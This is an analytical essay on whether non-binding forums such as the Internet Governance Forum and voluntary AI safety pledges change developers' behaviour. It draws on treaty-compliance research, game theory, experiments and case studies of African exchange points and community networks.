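# Do Governance Forums Without Decision-Making Power Change What Technology Developers Do?

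## What is a forum without decision-making power, and what would count as changing developers?

A forum without decision-making power can host discussions, make recommendations or collect pledges, but it cannot bind or punish its participants. Examples include the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy, and the international AI summits where companies make public promises about safety. It is an open question whether such forums change what developers build, test, release or withhold.

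There are more of these bodies every year. In July 2025 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held an AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva that drew more than ten thousand people from around 170 countries, according to Al Mesmar and Bouverot's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025). A year later the UN opened a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same city. Delegations from 163 countries attended the two-day meeting, which produced a summary, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At the 2026 UN climate conference, both governments and businesses could sign COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, whose signatories affirm that its objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations". In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies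 that agreed to ten principles for responsible AI development. Talks had begun two months earlier, after King Charles III invited participants to Dumfries House in Scotland, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

But a company can meet the exact terms of such a promise and still do what it would have done anyway.

### Three kinds of forum

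Standing discussion forums meet year after year but don't negotiate agreements. One example is the Internet Governance Forum, whose 2023 meeting in Kyoto had 9,279 participants, according to *Net Effects* (Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues, 2024). In technical coordination, engineers from rival firms agree on a specification that each firm is free to ignore. For example, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity has a standard for labelling where an image or recording came from. Pledge meetings produce a list of promises signed by companies. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments") in May 2024, and four more signed later.

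Companies at a pledge meeting make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own if broken. The Seoul commitments apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. These commitments center on the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

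### Five places to look for influence

A researcher who wants to know whether a forum mattered can look at any of five steps:

1. Discussion: an issue reaches the agenda, and people from companies hear about it or argue over it.
2. Pledge: a company promises something in public.
3. Published document: the company puts out a policy, a test report or a safety framework.
4. Changed practice: staff build, test, release or withhold something differently.
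5. Changed outcome: fewer accidents happen, say, or more people get online.

Evidence of one step does not establish the next. A pledge, for example, need not lead to a published document. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments. Only one, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. A company could therefore do the work it promised under the other seven without publishing a document about it. It could also publish a good policy that its engineers never read.

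Outcomes can also mislead. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) points out that the Soviet successor states met many of their environmental treaty obligations perfectly after the Soviet economy collapsed. The fall in output had reduced pollution independently of the treaties.

The steps also don't have to come in order. Engineers who meet at a forum may change a practice when they return to work, without a pledge or document in between, so the absence of a pledge does not prove that the discussion had no effect.

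Scholars of environmental treaties distinguish similar levels of effect. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* (Morin, Laurens and colleagues, 2025) adopts three from the political scientist Oran Young: institutional output (such as new rules), changes in behaviour, and changes in the natural world. The paper studies only output, where the causal chain is short enough to trace, and acknowledges that output does not guarantee the other two. Much research on AI pledges similarly studies documents rather than practices, because documents are far easier to collect.

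### Follow-through and effect

Follow-through is the share of its promises that a company kept. Effect is the difference between what developers did and what they would have done without the forum. Anyone with good enough records can measure follow-through, but researchers have to estimate effect because nobody observed what developers would have done otherwise.

Raustiala makes the same distinction for treaties, between compliance (behaviour matches the rule) and effectiveness (the rule caused a desired change in behaviour). Raustiala's example of compliance without effectiveness is the international whaling agreements. For most of their history they set total catch quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so recorded compliance was nearly perfect but the quotas had almost no effect. Even those records were unreliable, as evidence emerged later that the Soviet Union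 had falsified its catch data. Speed limits, the other example, seem to slow traffic even though most drivers break them. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a standard of reasonable speed, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the opening months, though most of these drivers came from out of state.

The two measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, ten companies sign a pledge to adopt some safety practice, and ten comparable companies do not sign.

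| | Had the practice at signing | Had it a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 signatories | 6 | 8 |
| 10 non-signatories | 2 | 3 |

Follow-through is 80%, because eight of the ten signatories now do what they promised. But six of them did it already. The signatories gained two companies in ten, the non-signatories gained one in ten with no pledge at all, and the estimated effect is what remains after subtraction:

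$$(80\% - 60\%) - (30\% - 20\%) = 10 \text{ percentage points}$$

The same table can easily be summarized in ways that make the forum look more effective. Comparing signatories with non-signatories at the end of the year gives a gap of 50 points, and comparing only the signatories before and after gives a difference of 20. The groups are so small that the whole 10-point estimate depends on one company's decision.

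The subtraction assumes that without the pledge, adoption in each group would have risen by one company in ten. That could easily be false. The two signatories that adopted the practice may have already scheduled it for that year, in which case the true effect is zero. Or perhaps the right comparison is between companies that still lacked the practice. One in eight of those non-signatories adopted it. At that rate, we would expect half an adoption among the four signatories without it, even if there had been no pledge. Two adopted it, so the estimate rises to 15 points. The pledge may also have influenced companies that never signed, in which case the subtraction understates its effect.

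Companies may also change their behavior because they expect regulation if voluntary action fails. Comparing signers with non-signers removes this effect only if it is equally strong in both groups. If it is stronger for large, visible companies, and those are the ones that sign, some of the effect of expected regulation will look like an effect of the pledge.

### Selection, and why high compliance can mislead

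In the example, the signatories started well ahead, six to two. Such a gap usually comes from selection, meaning that companies tend to join a pledge because they already do, or plan to do, what it requires. Wang and colleagues suspect this in the White House case, where the first companies to sign scored higher than the second group. Both groups had had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so the researchers hypothesize that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Selection raises follow-through, but free riders lower it by taking the reputation that a pledge gives without doing the work.

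Selection also affects what is promised. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make the standard argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. Other scholars had observed that states mostly comply with treaties and that enforcement plays little part in this, and had inferred that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and colleagues accept the observation but reject the inference. In their analogy, a school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsal is a waste of money, overlooking the possibility that her orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

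States choose which treaties to join, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to violate. Downs and colleagues therefore examine an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is hard to sustain where each party gains by cheating while the others comply. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. On this reasoning, a body that cannot punish anyone should mostly collect promises that are easy to keep.

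A high compliance score is therefore ambiguous. Participants may be keeping difficult promises without being forced to, or they may have made only easy ones, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The argument's proponents concede that it "fizzles" if the parties mainly need to coordinate and nobody gains by defecting. A shared technical standard is probably close to that case, since a firm that departs from it mostly cuts itself off. A promise to hold back a profitable model while rivals release theirs is different, because a firm could gain by breaking it.

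The best reply is that shallow agreements can deepen. Downs and colleagues allow that cooperation may begin with undemanding agreements. They cite research concluding that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Governments then amended it 19 times between 1990 and 2018, Morin and colleagues report, and some businesses that had lobbied against the treaty pushed for stricter rules once they had substitutes to sell. But deepening is not automatic, since governments have never amended the 1973 agreement on polar bears or the 1950 convention on birds. Across 647 environmental agreements, those that restrict trade tended to gain more amendments and members. This is not very encouraging for forums, because a meeting without powers cannot restrict trade.

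Raustiala has a reply that suits forums better. Governments that worry about breaching a treaty will keep its terms easy, so they may promise more when the promise is not binding. Countries around the North Sea made non-binding pledges to cut major pollutants by set percentages. These pledges went far beyond the countries' treaty commitments and proved fairly effective, and some later became binding rules. Raustiala calls the evidence "not robust" but thinks that such pledges work best alongside regular reviews of what each country has done. To defend a weak AI pledge this way, one would want to see a later, stricter version and some sign that the weak one helped to bring it about.

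### Which evidence deserves the most weight

Research on these forums relies on five kinds of evidence: participant interviews, scoring of public disclosures, before-and-after timing, comparison with non-members, and direct measurement. They are listed roughly from weakest to strongest for judging a forum's effect, though a careful interview study can be better evidence than a careless comparison with non-members.

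Interviews are good for finding out how a forum might have influenced people, including who met whom and what they did next, but poor at establishing how much changed. The British government commissioned a study of the Internet Governance Forum, for which Caeiro and colleagues interviewed 48 people with long experience of the forum, and 93% rated their support for its renewal at 4 or 5 out of 5. The sample presumably left out people who had stopped attending because they found the forum useless.

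Scoring public disclosures is more systematic, and other people can check the result. Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to sixteen companies, for 480 judgements in total. Two researchers scored each one independently and agreed on about 76% before discussing the rest. But the scores measure published documents, so a company that did the work without publishing anything about it got zero. Some companies with no model that makes images or audio still earned points for labelling AI-made images and audio. The scores also don't show what a company would have done without the commitments, and the researchers recommend that future pledges require companies to disclose this.

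Comparing conditions before and after a forum can at least show whether something changed. Africa had barely 12 working internet exchange points (sites where local networks swap traffic directly) in 2007 and 53 in 2023. Caeiro and colleagues class this growth as a direct impact of the forum and reconstruct some of the steps between the two. The dates alone can't rule out other causes that encouraged network building over those sixteen years.

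A comparison with non-members can remove such shared trends if someone recorded what both groups did before the members joined. Without that baseline, the comparison mostly measures differences that already existed between the groups. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places in Wang and colleagues' scoring. Membership may have raised their scores, or companies that would have scored well anyway may have been the ones that joined. This comparison is especially difficult for AI pledges because when most of the leading developers sign, few comparable companies remain outside.

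Direct measurement means observing the practice or outcome itself, and it is strongest when someone other than the company verifies it. Oil tankers show why it matters whether such a check is possible. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but almost nobody could observe the discharges, and the limits did little. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks on new ships. Compliance was far higher even though the tanks cost owners more, in part, Raustiala argues, because shipbuilders and the societies that certify ships for insurance could see whether a vessel had them. Ports also gained the power to detain ships that broke the rules, so this is not an example of influence without sanctions. Measurement this good shows whether owners followed through, but estimating the rule's effect also requires a comparison group or a well-supported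 account of what owners would otherwise have built.

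## How could a body with no power change what developers do?

A forum that cannot punish a company has to influence it through something the company already cares about. The company may not know about a problem, or may be waiting to see what its rivals do. It may want a better reputation or fear a new law. Some of its staff may want a change but lack the standing to get it. Each of these routes requires specific conditions and should leave specific evidence, so it helps to know which one a forum is supposed to use before looking for that evidence.

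### Learning about a problem

The least demanding way is to share information. Someone at a meeting describes a problem or a fix, an attendee reports it to their company, and the company acts because it now knows that doing so is in its own interest. Potoski and Prakash (2013) give the UN Global Compact as an example in *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes. The Compact is a network meant to teach firms about corporate responsibility by spreading good practice among them.

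Learning about a problem at a forum changes what a company does only if ignorance was the obstacle. A company that already knew about the problem and judged the fix too expensive will not change its mind because of another presentation. The person who attended also needs some access to the people who build the product. If learning explains the change, the firms that hadn't known should change first, soon after the meeting, and in ways that match details of what they heard there. Firms that stayed away should change too once the news reaches them.

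### Agreeing on a standard and agreeing to hold back

Often everyone knows about the problem, and the difficulty is what other firms will do. Two small games show why talk can be enough in some of these cases but not others. In each cell, the first number is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

In the first game, the companies decide whether to adopt a shared technical standard:

| | B adopts | B does not |
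|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the second, they decide whether to accept a costly restraint, such as delaying a profitable product for more testing:

| | B restrains | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

With the standard, if A thinks B will adopt with probability $p$, adopting is worth $4p$ on average and not adopting is worth 2, so A should adopt whenever $p$ is above one half. Two companies can fail to adopt the standard only because each doubts that the other will. A meeting that raises both companies' confidence above one half solves the problem, and afterwards neither gains by backing out.

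A's announcement is also believable. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that talk can be credible but doesn't generally lead to good outcomes, and it proposes two tests for a credible message. The sender should want to do what it announced if the listener believes it, and should want the listener to believe it only if it is telling the truth. "We will adopt" passes the first test because, once B adopts, A gets 4 by adopting and 2 by not adopting. It more or less passes the second, since a company that secretly planned not to adopt would get 2 whatever B did and so would gain nothing by lying. This result is a bit fragile, because if a holdout got 3 when its rival adopted, that company would gain by lying.

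Setting real standards also tends to involve some conflict, because each firm would like the common standard to be its own design. Farrell (1987) showed in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* that non-binding talk still helps, but cannot produce complete coordination when interests conflict even slightly. If a forum works by helping firms coordinate, adoption should start slowly, jump as firms see others adopt, and last without enforcement. Engineers' agreements on internet routing and the domain name system are an obvious place to look for this pattern.

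In the restraint game, expectations don't help. If B restrains, A gets 4 by not restraining and 3 by restraining. If B does not restrain, A gets 1 by not restraining and 0 by restraining. A therefore gains one point by not restraining, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A promise doesn't change these payoffs. If B believes A's promise and restrains, A still gains a point by breaking it. A also wants B to believe the promise whether or not A plans to keep it, so B should learn very little from it.

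Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, tested both kinds of game with students, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, who played ten rounds of each game with changing partners. In some sessions, one player in each pair sent a non-binding message about what they would do, and in others, one player saw the partner's previous move. In the game resembling the shared standard, pairs settled on the same choice 51% of the time with no information, 84% with messages and 67% with past moves visible. In the restraint game, players cooperated 22% of the time with no information and 40% with either messages or past moves.

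The order fits the theory, since messages worked better than past moves only where messages should be credible. But messages also nearly doubled cooperation in the restraint game, where the theory predicts no effect, probably because some people dislike breaking their word. It would be unwise to rely on that reluctance in companies, since 60% of choices in the laboratory were still uncooperative even though each round offered a chance at only one dollar.

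### Repetition and verification

Companies usually meet more than once, which gives them a way to respond to a broken promise. Suppose each company restrains until it catches the other cheating and then stops restraining for good. A breach gains one point now. If the other company catches it, the cheater gets 1 in every later round where it would have had 3, a loss of two points per round. Let $q$ be the chance of being caught, and let $\delta$ be how much a payoff in the next round counts relative to one today. Keeping the promise is then the better choice if

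$$1 \le q \cdot \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{1+2q}.$$

If the companies catch every breach, restraint can hold as long as they value the future at least a third as much as the present. If they catch one in four, they need to value it two thirds as much, and if they catch one in ten, five sixths. This is why outside verification matters so much for promises that companies have a reason to break. In this calculation the rival does the punishing, so a forum with no power to punish could still support restraint by making breaches visible.

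The calculation rests on assumptions that favour the forum. One is that there is no known last round, because a company has no reason to show restraint in a final round and therefore little reason to do so in the one before. A company that expects a single product launch to settle the market will have a low $\delta$, and even extensive inspection won't help much. Retaliation is also harder to target when there are many companies, because punishing one cheater means ending restraint towards all of them.

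Making behaviour visible appears to have much less effect when it has no consequences. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, put 195 German students into groups of five. Each student held 20 chips, most of them expensive to give up. A group could avoid a loss of €20 per person only by contributing more than half its chips, and each chip beyond that made the loss less likely. Students proposed a group target, pledged an amount and then contributed over two stages, and they could see one another's choices throughout. In three of the four versions they also graded one another's behaviour, at different points in the game, but the grades didn't affect anyone's payment.

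Grading raised targets and pledges more reliably than contributions. The largest rise in contributions, 19%, came when students knew that the grading would follow their final decisions, and even that was borderline statistically significant. All the groups that contributed a lot had pledged a lot, but many others made large pledges and did not fulfil them. Judging by pledges alone would therefore have overstated the value of peer review. If real promises hold because of repetition and verification, compliance should be best on the points outsiders can check, and it should break down soon after the first visible breach.

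### Reputation and the benefits of membership

Outsiders can also reward firms for restraint. Potoski and Prakash observe that some customers, investors, regulators and campaigners would like to reward responsible firms but can't tell which ones they are. A firm's own claims are hard to check and easy to withdraw. A voluntary programme with published rules gives its members a label that outsiders can recognize. Economists call such a label a club good because only members can use it and one member's use does not leave less for the others.

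In the restraint table, a company always gains one point by breaking its promise, so a label worth more than one point makes restraint the better choice, provided that a company that cheats loses the label. If cheaters lose it only some of the time, the label's value multiplied by the chance of losing it must exceed one. For example, a label worth two points works only if more than half of cheaters lose it.

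Potoski and Prakash describe the resulting design problem. Strict rules make the label more valuable but put firms off joining, or attract only firms that already met them. Lax rules attract many members but change little, and a label that every firm holds does little to identify the leaders. A programme can use outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions to stop members from shirking. A forum with no power can arrange disclosure and perhaps audits, but its strongest sanction is removing a name from a list.

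Consumers and investors may not reward responsible companies either. Consumers can leave it to others to pay extra for responsible products. In one experiment the review describes, women were more likely to buy clothes if told that the maker belonged to a programme for reducing water pollution, but the information had no effect on men or on shoppers in outlet stores. Investors may punish a firm for staying out of a programme without rewarding it for joining. That would give companies a strong reason to sign up but only a weak reason to do the work, which would encourage free riding.

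Membership can bring more concrete benefits than a good name. After the US Environmental Protection Agency started a voluntary programme called 33/50, its inspection rate fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other firms, though it had promised participants no special treatment. The US car industry requires many of its suppliers to adopt ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that is formally voluntary. In both cases, a regulator or large customer with power over the firm backed the programme. A forum with such a backer may well change behaviour, but one should not expect the same from a forum without one.

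If forums influence developers through reputation, firms that sell to the public should respond most, and they should improve on what a scorecard measures while neglecting the rest. If members join for a specific benefit, they should do about as much as the benefit requires and lose interest when it ends.

### The threat of regulation

Companies may also act because they expect a law if they do not. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this as a three-stage game. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see the result and decide whether to organize and lobby for stricter rules. Finally, firms produce and sell under the resulting rules. In the model, firms can cut just enough pollution that lobbying is no longer worth the trouble for consumers.

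The threat of regulation works best when it is moderately difficult for consumers to organize. If organizing is very hard, firms face no threat and do nothing. If it is very easy, firms may be unable to satisfy campaigners with concessions they would accept, so they may not try. Firms also have a free-rider problem, because a company escapes the new law whether or not it helped prevent it. In the model, firms can pre-empt regulation in more situations if they can coordinate their voluntary cuts. A forum could plausibly help by giving companies a place to agree on a joint offer, while the threat itself comes from legislators or campaigners.

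Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American releases of seventeen toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. They found lower releases in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, after correcting for the possibility that pollution itself leads people to join. This is decent evidence that firms respond to organized public pressure, but weaker evidence that they respond to the threat of law in particular, since conservation-minded neighbours and customers can also hurt a firm's reputation directly.

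The timing of a company's efforts should help to show whether it is responding to the forum or to the threat of regulation. Efforts driven by the threat of regulation should follow the progress of bills more closely than the schedule of forum meetings, and should weaken when a bill fails. Companies that never signed a commitment should also respond if the bill would cover them.

### Employees who already want the change

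A public promise can strengthen one side of an argument inside a company. An engineer who wants more testing can point to a document that the chief executive signed, and a manager who refuses must explain why the company should break its word. This works only if the company has such employees, they know about the promise, and its wording is specific enough to settle the argument. Volkswagen shows what can happen when staff have only their own objections. Its engineers complained to management about software that cut diesel emissions only during official tests, but they did not go to the authorities, and the company sold the cars.

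Evidence for this route would mostly be inside companies, in memos that cite the promise or in budgets and job openings that follow it. Staff might also quote the promise in public when they think their employer has broken it. If this route is real, firms with nobody arguing for the change would probably sign and carry on as before.

An experiment on a professional code of ethics is relevant to part of this question. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, describes its code as a basis for ethical decision making. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested that claim on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about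 half of them that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and told the others that it rested on the ACM code, showing them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read eleven short scenarios, most based on real dilemmas that developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In the scenario that resembled the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

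This is a reason to doubt that publishing principles is enough, but it is less decisive than it sounds. The comparison group also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the study measured what a specific code adds to a general statement. With only about fifty professionals in each group, the study would often miss a difference smaller than roughly 27 percentage points. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of those who saw the code chose one option, compared with 50% of those who had not seen it, and even that gap was not statistically significant after correction for testing many scenarios. McNamara and colleagues also cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no effect.

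More importantly, the on-screen scenarios left out the workplace. Participants had no manager pressing a deadline and no colleagues to recruit, and nobody could audit them or hold them to their answers. They reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they would do at work. A code might still give an employee grounds to refuse an order, but the study couldn't test this because nobody gave orders. The result is evidence against the idea that reading a code changes an individual's judgement, but it provides little evidence about whether a public commitment changes who wins an argument inside a company.

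The same study offers weak evidence that learning can change what developers do. When asked about related news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them chose to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggest that vivid examples may influence developers more than principles do. But they did not randomly assign which students knew the story, and students who follow such news may have been more cautious anyway.

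### Pledges that relieve pressure

All of these routes assume that a pledge adds to the pressure on companies. But a pledge could reduce that pressure if legislators or the public conclude that the companies have the problem under control. Safeguards could then end up weaker than they would have been without the pledge, even if the companies kept it fully.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry took part. Malhotra (2019) reports simulations based on these results, in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases with no voluntary action, 16% when all companies took a weak measure, and 4% when all took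 a strong one. Companies could therefore get most of the political benefit from a weak commitment, provided that they all made it.

A later attempt to find the effect mostly failed. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two studies with more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the US population. Reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste did not measurably change support for bottle deposit laws. Reading about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. People who read about Walmart were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support for regulation. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, a belief associated with more support. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier test of industry-wide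 action, they found no effect in the full sample and a drop in support of under two points among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information.

The effect on the general public is probably small and could go either way. But the newer studies did not test activists or officials, the people who campaign for bills and write them. A pledge could also slow a law down without changing anybody's opinion, by giving legislators a reason to wait. The formal model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* predicts such delay, along with savings in administrative costs. Pre-emption is not always harmful. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, under certain assumptions about lobbying, consumers who let a law be pre-empted do better than if they had fought for it, because they get cleaner production without paying for a campaign.

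Whether a particular pledge displaced a law therefore has to be judged case by case. Showing that it did requires a specific proposal that had a real chance of passing when the companies signed, and evidence that decision-makers dropped, weakened or postponed that proposal because of the pledge. If legislators instead copied the pledge into law, or cited broken promises as a reason to act, the displacement hypothesis is wrong for that case. The same test applies to the AI pledges made since 2023.

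## What has the Internet Governance Forum changed in twenty years?

The Internet Governance Forum does not collect pledges from companies, so any influence it has on them comes from discussion and the contacts people make there. In 2005, governments agreed to create it in the Tunis Agenda, the closing document of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). Paragraph 72 gives the forum twelve tasks. Most are forms of talk, such as discussing public policy, exchanging good practice and advising on how to make internet access cheaper in developing countries. The forum may also make recommendations "where appropriate". *Beyond permanence* (Cassa and Esterhuysen, 2026) quotes paragraph 77, under which the forum has no oversight function, replaces no existing body and takes no part in running the internet.

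A dispute that the summit did not settle helps explain these limits. Governments disagreed about whether the United States should keep overseeing the domain name system, which turns names such as icann.org into numerical addresses. A new body with authority would probably have had to take some from the United States or from ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates domain names. A forum that only hosted discussion left their authority intact and gave critics of the American role a place in the UN to raise the matter every year.

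### How the forum works

The UN Secretary-General convenes the annual meeting, and a different country usually hosts it each year. Participants propose sessions, and an advisory group of about forty people from governments, companies, civil society and technical organisations chooses among them. The 2025 meeting in Norway drew more than 9,000 participants from 165 countries, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Report on the Implementation of the Outcomes of the World Summit* (2025). The meeting's main output was a set of "messages" summarising the discussions. Newcomers outnumbered returning participants every year from 2018 to 2023, so most people at a given meeting have had little chance to deal with one another there before.

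Work also continues between meetings. Dynamic coalitions are groups that form around a topic and may publish manuals or declarations. There were 32 in 2025, on subjects including public libraries and the interplanetary internet. National, regional and youth forums follow the same format as the global forum. The Tunis Agenda did not mention them, but their number grew from 43 in 2015 to 177 in 2025. They run independently, though the global forum's secretariat recognizes only those that are open, non-commercial and include several kinds of participant.

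### The 2024 study

The British-commissioned study by Caeiro and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to find out what the forum has achieved. The DNS Research Federation, a UK non-profit, produced it to inform the UN's 2025 review of the forum. The research ran from October 2023 to February 2024. The researchers interviewed 48 people who had attended at least two meetings or held leadership roles in internet governance. They also ran automated text analysis on about 1,500 documents containing 12 million words, mostly workshop proposals and transcripts.

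The text analysis shows what people talked about. Disinformation entered the ten most discussed topics in 2017, for example, and artificial intelligence peaked in 2018 and returned in 2023. This is decent evidence that the agenda follows events, but it can't show that anyone acted differently afterwards.

For that, the study relies mainly on interviews and desk research. Interviewees rated how strongly they agreed that they could think of at least one useful policy impact in their region or field. The average was 4.3 out of 5, and 70% gave a 4 or a 5. Thinking of one example should be easy for people with this much experience, so it is a bit surprising that three in ten gave a lower rating. The interviewers also asked for success stories, which became the case studies. Caeiro and colleagues set out to document how the forum had "generated a positive impact", and a study designed this way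 was very unlikely to find no positive impact.

They divide the results into direct impact, where they found strong evidence that the forum influenced an outcome, and indirect impact, where the forum contributed but other influences probably mattered too. The direct impacts are internet exchange points, community networks, the spread of national and regional forums, and the training of young leaders from developing countries. The last two are largely growth of the forum itself, so the case for direct impact outside it depends on exchange points and community networks.

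### Exchange points in Africa

Without a local exchange point, data passing between two networks in the same city may travel abroad and back at the providers' expense. The equipment can be cheap. At a Pacific regional forum in 2017, the address registry APNIC put the cost of setting up an exchange point at $1,000. It is harder to get competing operators to trust one another and regulators to allow the exchange point. This problem is close to the shared-standard game, where talk should help.

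Caeiro and colleagues describe a chain of events linking forum discussions to the building of internet exchange points. In 2007, the global forum began holding sessions on exchange points, and the subject appeared in the official summaries of eight of the nine annual meetings from 2008 to 2016. From 2012, regional forums discussed who would pay. One organiser used the process to win a grant, and Luxembourg's government and an EU-Africa infrastructure fund provided more money. National forums then brought rival operators together with regulators to discuss obstacles, such as whether an exchange point needed a licence. Some governments changed or clarified their rules, and operators built the exchange points.

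Each link is plausible, and the grants at least should have left a paper trail. But the study does not follow any one African exchange point from a forum session to its opening, or name the African countries that changed their laws. The figure of 12 exchange points in 2007 appears to come from one interviewee's memory. Taking it at face value, growth looks like this:

| Year | Exchange points in Africa | Added per year since the previous count |
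|---|---|---|
| 2007 | about 12 | |
| 2010 | 19 | 2.3 |
| 2020 | 46 | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 53 | 2.3 |

The pace of growth hardly changed. Growth might have been faster after 2012 if the regional forums' work on funding had been decisive, but four counts are too few to rule out a decisive effect. The first count also dates from the year the sessions began, so there is no earlier trend to compare with.

Operators had good reasons to build exchange points anyway. ICANN and the Internet Society's *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum* (2025) cites research showing that Kenya's exchange point saved local providers nearly $1.5 million a year. The exchange point also cut delays on local traffic from 200–600 milliseconds to 2–10. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, had itself been arguing for exchange points, including at a West African forum in 2016.

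Accounts also differ in how much credit they give the forum. The evidence supports the most cautious account, from ICANN and the Internet Society, which write that knowledge and relationships from the forum "contributed" to the growth. Caeiro and colleagues call the forum a "key driver". InternetNZ's *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum*, a summary of the 2025 report, goes further and attributes the growth simply to "sharing ideas at IGF sessions".

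### Community networks and the Brazilian regulator

Community networks are local networks that residents own and run, often in remote places where commercial providers see no profit. They may need a licence or radio spectrum, and telecoms rules do not always provide for such small operators.

After discussions at the 2015 meeting, supporters formed the Dynamic Coalition on Community Connectivity. In 2016, development funders from Canada and Sweden paid for early work, and the coalition adopted a declaration with policy recommendations. It also produced a manual on building community networks. When Brazil's telecoms regulator, Anatel, recognized community networks in 2020, it cited the manual in its announcement as defining a model that could be "adopted and scaled" in Brazil.

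This is probably the best single piece of evidence in the study, because Anatel made the decision and names a coalition's manual in a public document. It shows that the manual reached the regulator and that officials found it useful. Anatel might still have made the same decision without it, since officials often cite documents that support what they already want to do.

The evidence for other countries is weaker. Caeiro and colleagues report that Argentina, Bolivia, Kenya and Mexico introduced licences for community networks, and that Kenya committed to supporting around 100 of them from its universal service funds. But the study does not date the licences, so some may predate the coalition. The main witness to the coalition's influence represented the Association for Progressive Communications, one of the two groups that led the campaign. Funding may also explain some of the networks' growth,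 since the Internet Society distributed more than $3.1 million to 85 of them between 2020 and 2024.

### The end of American oversight

In March 2014, the US government announced that it would give up its oversight of the IANA functions, the central record-keeping for domain names and internet addresses. It asked the internet community to write a transition plan, which took two years, and the handover followed at the end of September 2016. Caeiro and colleagues count this as an indirect impact of the forum. Interviewees said the forum let the people drafting the plan test ideas informally and learn what others would accept. One, from the digital rights group Access Now, doubted that the international settlement would have happened without the forum, but said it was "not the only reason".

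That may be right, but a separate formal process produced the plan, the US government had to approve it, and the forum held its first session on the announcement four months afterwards. The strongest case for influence would be that years of earlier argument at the forum had softened positions, but the study's only evidence for this is recollections. The study also notes that the topic disappeared from the forum's annual reports after the handover, and treats this as perhaps the clearest sign that everyone accepted a result "significantly shaped and socialised at the IGF". The topic's disappearance suggests that the argument was over, but the same would have happened if the argument had been settled elsewhere.

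ICANN, whose own governance was at stake, is more cautious. In their joint report, ICANN and the Internet Society list forum sessions about ICANN and then list the reforms, but they do not claim that the sessions led to the reforms.

### Platforms and online harms

Caeiro and colleagues also claim that the forum influenced how governments and platforms respond to disinformation, abuse and extremist content. This claim bears most directly on what developers build, but it has the least evidence of any in the study.

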